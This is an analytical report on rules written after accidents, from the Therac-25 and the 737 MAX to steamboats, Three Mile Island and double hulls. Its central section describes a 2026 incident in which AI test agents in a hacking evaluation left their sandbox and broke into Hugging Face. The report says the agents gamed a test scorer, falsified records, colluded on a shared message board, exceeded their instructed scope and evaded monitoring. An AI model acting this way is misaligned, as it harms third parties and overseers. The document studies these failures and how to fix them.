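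On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. She pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get off the table. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, reportedly said an overdose was impossible, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An outside engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received an overdose, and both men died.

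The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause by working through the keystrokes with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction that the operator finished within that time. The beam then kept its X-ray settings while the turntable moved to the electron position. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

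Hager correctly diagnosed the Tyler accidents, but the error he found was not the machine's only fault. On 17 January 1987, a different software error gave another patient in Yakima an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April. An AECL manager said that changes planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented the overdose.

### What the wrong diagnosis delayed

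Some people had proposed better remedies long before anyone found the software errors. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose fault, so that an operator could not press a key and continue. AECL did not fit the device, and it cut the number of permitted retries from five to three instead of requiring a full shutdown. The company had just told its customers that the machine was 100,000 times safer, which probably made further changes seem less urgent.

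The independent check would have addressed what went wrong in the fatal 1987 accident in Yakima, where the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. It might not have prevented the deaths in Tyler, where the turntable was in a valid position but the beam had the wrong settings. A full shutdown would probably have spared the first Tyler patient his second dose and could have roughly halved the dose in Yakima, where the operator also pressed the key to continue. In February 1987, about seventeen months after the consultant's report, the FDA insisted on a turntable interlock and told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine.

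AECL had the best information about its own machine and much to lose by admitting it was unsafe. A hospital employee identified the Tyler fault. This is one reason to have independent investigators, though they still depend on the manufacturer for much of the evidence.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, was a new version of an old design. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The sensor was faulty, and MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had asked to remove MCAS from the flight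 manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed.

Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both referred pilots to an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, meaning uncommanded movement of the tail surface that helps control pitch. Neither mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. The agency later explained that it wanted pilots to follow the procedure without stopping to troubleshoot an unfamiliar system.

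This made some sense, because the procedure included two switches that would stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But pilots first had to recognise the problem. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure looked and felt significantly different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

The FAA's mistake was narrower than AECL's. It knew that MCAS had played a part and that Boeing needed to redesign the system, and it expected a fix by July 2019. But it overestimated how far it could rely on pilots in the meantime.

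On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. The House committee notes that the estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a period of about 30 years, and only one pilot in 100 responding wrongly. But only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying at the time. If every aircraft carried the same risk each year, the estimate implied perhaps a few per cent chance of another crash before the fix arrived.

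That may help explain why officials let the aircraft fly, although it doesn't settle whether a few per cent was acceptable. The calculation also depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. The independent review that The Columbian describes criticised the FAA's method for using subjective judgements instead of data.

Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a delay he considered catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA. In January 2019, the company was still proposing that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

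On 14 February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, Britain and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA waited to ground it until 13 March, when Boeing showed it flight data from the two crashes side by side. A second crash within five months makes the FAA's estimate much harder to believe, although it does not prove the estimate wrong.

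### The 2020 law

After the second crash, attention moved from the pilots to the aircraft's design and to how the FAA had certified it. The House committee investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. In its report, the committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's secrecy and weak oversight by the FAA.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and parts of it can be criticized for relying on hindsight. For example, it treats an engineer's 2016 question about faulty sensor data as a missed warning but gives no count of similar questions that turned out not to matter. The simulator test is stronger evidence, because the pilot considered the result catastrophic at the time.

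Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* attributes the changes to the two crashes. Before the crashes, the FAA had let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The Act kept this system but required the FAA to approve those employees directly, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* highlights the Act's restrictions on delegating decisions about key safety features. Manufacturers also had to adopt safety management systems that include confidential employee reporting, according to *Division V* from Senator Cantwell's office.

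The law fits the later diagnosis much better than the earlier one. If Congress had legislated in November 2018, it might well have concentrated on pilot training. Stricter enforcement of the old rules would not have been enough either, because both Boeing and the FAA concluded that the certification of MCAS had complied with them. The Act's effect on deaths is hard to measure because fatal crashes of new airliners are so rare. Boeing's safety problems also continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, which was a failure of production, not design.

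### Rules that work without a full diagnosis

A government can sometimes act before it knows why an accident happened. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed the patients in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the machine kept blowing its fuses, and a physicist later traced the failures to this error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off, so no patient was at risk even before anyone knew about the error.

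The final repairs to the Therac-25 worked in a similar way. A new hardware circuit stopped the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the cause. Leveson and Turner believed that "there is always another software bug." They quote an FDA official who could not be certain that all the dangerous software errors were gone but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

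Such a safeguard requires someone to know what the dangerous event looks like and be able to stop it without relying on the part that failed. The Therac-25's dose monitor did not meet this condition, because the strong beam overloaded it and made it show an underdose. The pilots of the 737 MAX did not meet it either. The FAA was counting on them to stop the nose-down movement whatever its cause, but the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off confusing warnings in the cockpit.

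A temporary halt can also work before anyone knows the cause of an accident. The first countries to ground the 737 MAX did so before investigators had explained the second crash. A halt is expensive, and it is easier to justify when other aircraft or machines can do the same job, but a government can lift it if its suspicion proves wrong.

A reporting rule is less burdensome and can help investigators find the cause. When the Therac-25 accidents began, American hospitals did not have to report them to the manufacturer or the FDA, and users in one city did not know about injuries in another. A government study found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress made reporting mandatory for health-care facilities in 1990.

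For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to the beam cut-off is a limit on what an agent can reach, such as Replit's separation of live databases from development ones. Such limits are useful while the explanation of an accident is still changing, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in changed. But most of these limits are software, so an agent that can find security flaws may be able to get past them. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, which revisits the case thirty years later, warns of a similar problem in physical machines, where software often controls whatever hardware backups remain.

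## The Hugging Face break-in and the dispute over its cause

In July OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. About five weeks later, in late August, outside investigators reported that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and had mostly been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. People still disagree about why the agents went so far, and each explanation suggests a different rule.

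### What happened in July

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate models from outside systems. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released to the public, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

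The runs began on 7 July, with tens of thousands of agents working in parallel and each supposedly cut off from the rest. The next day agents started leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. The busiest message board began with an agent asking for help on a task it had found to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

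Agents also used a previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. On 10 July they found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and by the afternoon of 11 July they were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents continued to break into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

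Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the model. The company said it might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with no restrictions, but did not consider that the intrusion might have come from a developer's own test.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the two companies realised they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The alert was internal, but the statement left out that OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had gone public.

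### From test answers to the scorer

In the same statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Journalists repeated this account for weeks. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* later acknowledged that the publication had made the error "ever since the initial attack".

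Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' messages and written reasoning and found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But the agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that the scorer would check a record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days working on ways to fool the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues about the scorer.

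In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

The evidence about motive is good but not precise. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest period, but did not have time to check the labels carefully. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than baseless. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the investigators' report, still described the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

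The difference affects what a rule should require. If the agents had only been after answers, keeping the answers out of reach would have been a sensible fix. But it would not stop an agent that already has the answers from trying to hide how it got them.

### A badly built sandbox

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Kate Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, attributes the break-in mainly to corporate carelessness. She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment, exposed another company to harm, and then described the failure in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She worries that lawmakers who accept this description will choose a kill switch, a remedy for an overpowerful machine. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for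 harm to third parties.

Klonick quoted two security experts who took a similar view. Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research called it a massive control failure. Another critic, Hutchins, said in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI was not watching its models closely enough to stop them.

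Some people online claimed that OpenAI had staged the incident for publicity, though Klonick did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training afterwards, which would be an expensive way to get attention.

Much of what OpenAI published a month later supports the critics, especially on monitoring. Agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through the same package service. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

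On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service offline, and the next day staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Those in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant, and the agents had a new message board within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

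OpenAI also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the behaviour the system needed to catch. Still, agents were writing openly about their plans, so a monitor would not have needed to be sophisticated to detect them.

Klonick went too far in writing that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". They got out through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. The test also required switching off the filters, because a developer cannot learn how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for running such tests at all. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI removed one protection without making sure the others were strong enough,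 and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had defeated them.

### Training that rewarded cheating

A weak sandbox can explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them tried. OpenAI attributes the attempts partly to training.

Developers train these models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic check grades the result, and training makes behaviour that earned a good grade more likely. If a model passes the check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens that behaviour too.

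When OpenAI searched its old training records, it found several examples. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there.

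OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common, at least in the run for which it published a measurement. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

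The test then gave agents many opportunities to act on this habit. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

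This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own records. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar model that did not receive these rewards. The outside investigators could not examine the training, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it trained and used the research model.

In remarks from July that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. This training is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. If he was right, the break-in is poor evidence that such training fails. But he also thought that models with the training might have done the same thing.

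### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The agents understood the rule they broke. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended. They found no agent that had decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

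Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part. A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which had found the stolen credentials, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. Across about 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

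Weaker evidence supports the conclusion some people draw from this, that the models were working against OpenAI more generally. The agents put great effort into deceiving the automatic scorer and getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. Most of the clearer examples involved misleading descriptions on files the agents had sent to Hugging Face.

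The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of what caused its actions, but it may be incomplete. The safest conclusion is that many agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway, to get a better score or to help other agents. There is no good evidence that they had a lasting aim of resisting OpenAI.

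### Which explanations can be true together

These explanations are mostly compatible. Training can make a model inclined to cheat, an impossible task can give it a reason to, and a weak sandbox can let the cheating reach another company's servers. An agent can also knowingly break a rule because training rewarded similar behaviour.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the setting mattered a great deal. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This supports the critics who blame the missing safeguards, but it also means that the models had this tendency when the safeguards were absent.

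Klonick and Cotra disagree mainly about what to fix. Klonick wants Congress to regulate how the companies contain their models, and doubts that rules should start from the idea of rogue models. Cotra told Axios that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes. She wants enforced minimum standards and a science of training models that are not motivated to cheat.

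The events of July give each of them some support. The agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had just repaired, as Cotra would expect. But better monitoring could probably have stopped them without any change to the models. The House bill's remedy, a legal duty to be able to shut a model down, would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI's staff could already stop the tests and had decided in June not to.

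### How far to trust the investigation

The outside investigators could only study what OpenAI gave them. They spent six days on its premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

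The takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July was also outside their scope. Platformer quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that agents set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI but argues that the public evidence does not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

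At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to mislead the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Axios reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

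Their conclusions changed as they saw more. They began the first visit with about 80 transcripts. By the second they had about 285, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. One of their most important findings, that agents had successfully falsified some of the records, came only on the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts.

Critics objected that an inquiry is not independent if the company under examination chooses the questions, can redact the report and decides whether to invite the same people back. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, accepted part of this, writing that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. They stood by their conclusions and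 argued that bringing in outside researchers so early, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, set "an excellent precedent".

The critics are right that this inquiry was not independent in the way an official air crash investigation is. But OpenAI supplied more data after the investigators pointed out gaps, and it allowed them to publish a report that contradicts OpenAI's own account of the agents' main motive. The inquiry's narrow scope is a bigger problem than the redactions, because no outsider has tested the explanation based on training. METR itself has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

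### Incidents at other developers

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported. According to The Decoder, METR had pointed to Anthropic's reports of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested in a recent study of hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Platformer.

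These reports make it harder to blame one company's badly configured sandbox. They do not show whether training or containment matters more, because the big developers train and test their models in broadly similar ways and may share weaknesses in both.

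## Rules after accidents that reduced harm

Nobody can yet measure what a law passed after the Hugging Face break-in would achieve, but older industries have longer records. American steamboats, nuclear reactors and oil tankers all became safer after notorious accidents led to new rules, and researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement came from the rules.

### Steamboat boilers

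The historian Louis Hunter estimated that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Most of the explosions happened at or near a dock. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the main engine shaft also drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning to avoid the delay of building up steam again. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered.

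People on the rivers knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but not why. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the problem. Historians usually call this the first federal research grant. From 1831 to 1836, a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

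Congress passed no law until the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The act that followed required every boiler to be inspected twice a year. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) describes how badly this worked. Federal judges appointed inspectors they often knew little about, and boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars for each inspection. A captain could choose the most lenient inspector along his route. The act did not define a sound boiler or require a pressure test. One of its few specific instructions, to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, may sometimes have caused explosions.

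The act also relied on punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could face a manslaughter charge, but The Waterways Journal counts only 18 prosecutions and nine convictions in ten years. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

By 1852 western boat owners themselves wanted a different system, partly so that the government would pay for it. A second act created the federal Steamboat Inspection Service. Once a year its inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Owners had to use iron plate stamped with its quality and fit safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a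 patent safety guard that the Treasury introduced under the act.

The table below covers the western rivers. Its totals come from multiplying the yearly accident rates in Langlois and colleagues by their estimates of distance travelled. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| | 1831–38 (before either act took effect) | 1839–52 (under the 1838 act) | 1853–60 (under the 1852 act) |
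|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 63 | 151 | 47 |
| Deaths | 735 | 1,557 | 578 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 21 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 246 | 92 | 28 |

Each journey became safer in the years before the 1852 act, because travel grew much faster than deaths. Yearly deaths still rose, and a letter to Scientific American recalled that before the act "disasters were constantly on the increase".

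Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 act had a large effect on safety, but they found no effect from the 1838 act, after allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. Deaths per mile fell by 62% after the 1838 act and by 70% after the 1852 act, but boats had been getting safer since the 1820s, as mechanics and boilermakers made many small improvements, and 1838 was an unusually deadly year. If the pattern from before the 1852 act had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred.

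Some of that difference may have other causes. Shortly before 1852, owners began fitting glass water gauges, stronger boiler ends and pumps that kept working at the dock. The Franklin Institute's findings had also just reached a wide audience. The Institute had printed 500 copies of its report, but in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

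Langlois and colleagues checked the date of the change by rerunning their analysis as if the law had passed in other years. They found no significant change at 1848 or 1850, which supports the law as the explanation, but somewhat weaker changes at 1854 and 1856. The estimated benefit also shrank, from 77% fewer explosions per mile than expected in 1853 to 42% fewer in 1860, so the act may partly have brought forward improvements that owners would have made later. Even so, it probably prevented dozens of explosions in its first eight years.

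### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators did not realise this and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, but no instrument directly showed that the cooling water was turning to steam. Little radiation escaped, and it was estimated to cause, on average, 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles.

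After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny. Its report six months later, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the fundamental problems were with people and organisations, and that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which automatic systems would have to handle. They had paid much less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and require operators to make the right decisions.

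The operators' training had not prepared them for such a leak, and their written procedures were confusing. Operators at another plant had made a similar mistake in 1977 without serious consequences. In a memo written 13 months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor systems for both plants, urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent no new ones.

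This diagnosis was better supported than most. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) compared eight investigations and found that most agreed on the causes. It also found that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known about many of the deficiencies but considered most of them unimportant.

The Kemeny Commission warned that more regulation could make matters worse. Utilities already put so much effort into complying with complex rules that they had come to treat compliance as proof of safety. The commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, which did not happen, and to have the industry set and police its own standards.

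The NRC responded with an action plan that focused on training and on redesigning control rooms. It inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s, it kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, accredits their training programmes and circulates reports of problems at other plants. Every American nuclear utility had joined by the end of 1980. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

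### Measuring reactor safety

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for statistical analysis, so *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied unplanned shutdowns instead. More than 70% of these began with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. An unplanned scram is usually a response to a fault, and at high power it puts great stress on the plant, which can cause further faults.

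The study covered 47 plants and 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. A plain count of shutdowns would mislead, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident and a closed plant cannot shut down. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk at each moment while a plant was running:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*)

Here *t* is the time since the plant last started up, and *h*₀(*t*) is a pattern common to all plants. The term *bx* adjusts for circumstances such as the time since refuelling. Each plant has its own value of *a* in each period, so changes in *a* show how that plant's risk changed after adjusting for *h*₀(*t*) and *bx*.

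Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. It fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none.

All American plants came under the new regime at about the same time, so the study had no comparison group. Plants also tend to improve with experience, but this improvement normally slows after the first decade. Here it sped up, around the time new training programmes and control rooms would have started to make a difference.

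The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved the most. The reforms could explain this, because inspectors had reason to concentrate on the worst plants, but so could regression to the mean. David and colleagues reject that explanation because the best plants did not get noticeably worse. Their argument is incomplete, because several of the best plants did get worse relative to the falling average. But regression to the mean cannot explain why average risk across all 47 plants fell by half.

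A more serious problem is that unplanned shutdowns may be a poor measure of the risk of a major accident. Before 1979, the plant with the lowest shutdown risk in the sample was Three Mile Island's other reactor, which had the same valve flaw that contributed to the accident. The study is therefore good evidence that plants ran more reliably, but weaker evidence that a meltdown became less likely.

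### What the nuclear reforms cost

The reforms saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity by reducing unplanned shutdowns at the 27 plants that improved significantly. The costs are harder to total. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. They add that state regulators became more likely to refuse to let utilities recover their operating costs.

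The new rules probably burdened plants still under construction the most. When the Kemeny Commission reported, 92 plants had construction permits. American reactors that opened in the 1980s cost far more to build than those of the early 1970s, and utilities abandoned many others before finishing them. The accident was only one reason. Construction costs had been climbing steeply before 1979, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made every delay expensive. Redesigning half-built plants to meet the new rules added to those delays.

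Coal supplied some of the electricity that the abandoned reactors would have produced, and air pollution from coal kills people. A full assessment of the reforms would weigh those deaths against the gain in reactor safety, as would a full assessment of the reactor closures after Fukushima. Studies of shutdowns cannot make that comparison, so the evidence supports the claim that the reforms made existing plants run better but leaves open whether they reduced harm overall.

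### Double hulls

The Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. The next year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers and oil barges in American waters to have double hulls and set dates for retiring single-hulled vessels. Most large single-hulled vessels had to stop carrying oil to the United States by 2010, and the last of them by 2015. Soon after the act passed, international rules required a similar change in the rest of the world's fleet.

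A single-hulled tanker's outer plating is also the wall of its cargo tanks, so a hole in the plating lets oil out. A double-hulled tanker has a second wall inside the first, usually a couple of metres away. If the ship hits a rock and only the outer wall tears, the oil stays in. PWSRCAC's *Double Hull Tanker Review*, from a citizens' council for the Alaskan waters where the spill happened, reports several such accidents that caused no pollution. It also points out that a double hull does not prevent the accident itself.

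Spills declined soon after the act, but not because of double hulls. No tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in American waters from 1991 to 1995, and owners did not have to retire any single-hulled vessels until 1995, according to a review from the National Academies Press. The review's committee credited stricter inspections by ports and by the companies that hire tankers, along with owners' fear of the cost of a spill. The act had raised that cost by making owners liable for more of the damage. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on the committee's judgement rather than a statistical test.

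Better evidence on double hulls came later, from oil spills that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. In regressions on individual accidents, a double hull reduced spill size by an average of 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. Double-hulled vessels were generally newer, so these estimates depend on how well the analysis separated the effect of the hull from the effects of age and equipment.

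Barges accounted for about half of the oil that vessels spilled in American waters from 1991 to 1995, and tankers for only about a tenth. With that mix, reductions of 20% for barges and 62% for tankers would lower the total by roughly a sixth. But there was no disaster in those years, whereas a few enormous spills had made up most of the total over the previous two decades, and Congress wrote the rule with that kind of accident in mind.

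The committee estimated that replacing the world's single-hulled fleet with double-hulled ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than using new single-hulled ships, or about ten cents per barrel of oil. Costs were higher for American domestic shipping, which had to use expensive American-built vessels.

Some early double-hulled ships also introduced a new danger because designers, to save money or space, had left out the wall that normally divides the cargo tanks down the middle. On average these ships would lose about twice as much oil in an accident as double-hulled ships with the wall, and in the worst accidents they would lose more than single-hulled ones. Four of the 19 designs the committee analysed could become unstable while loading or unloading, and several ships had already done so at terminals. All of these designs complied with the rules, which regulators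 had written for single hulls. By 1997 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, was preparing a stability requirement for new tankers and had issued guidance for existing ones.

Congress chose the double hull before anyone had fully compared the alternatives. After the act passed, the National Research Council studied 17 tanker designs and found that none was best in every kind of accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC: Double Hulls Not a Sure Cure for Tanker Spills*. The double hull was among the designs that offered the best value for money, so Congress made a reasonable choice, though perhaps partly by luck.

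### What the three cases share

Three successes cannot show why rules succeed, because failed rules may have had the same features. Comparing the two steamboat acts is more informative, because both dealt with the same danger on the same rivers but only the 1852 act had a detectable effect.

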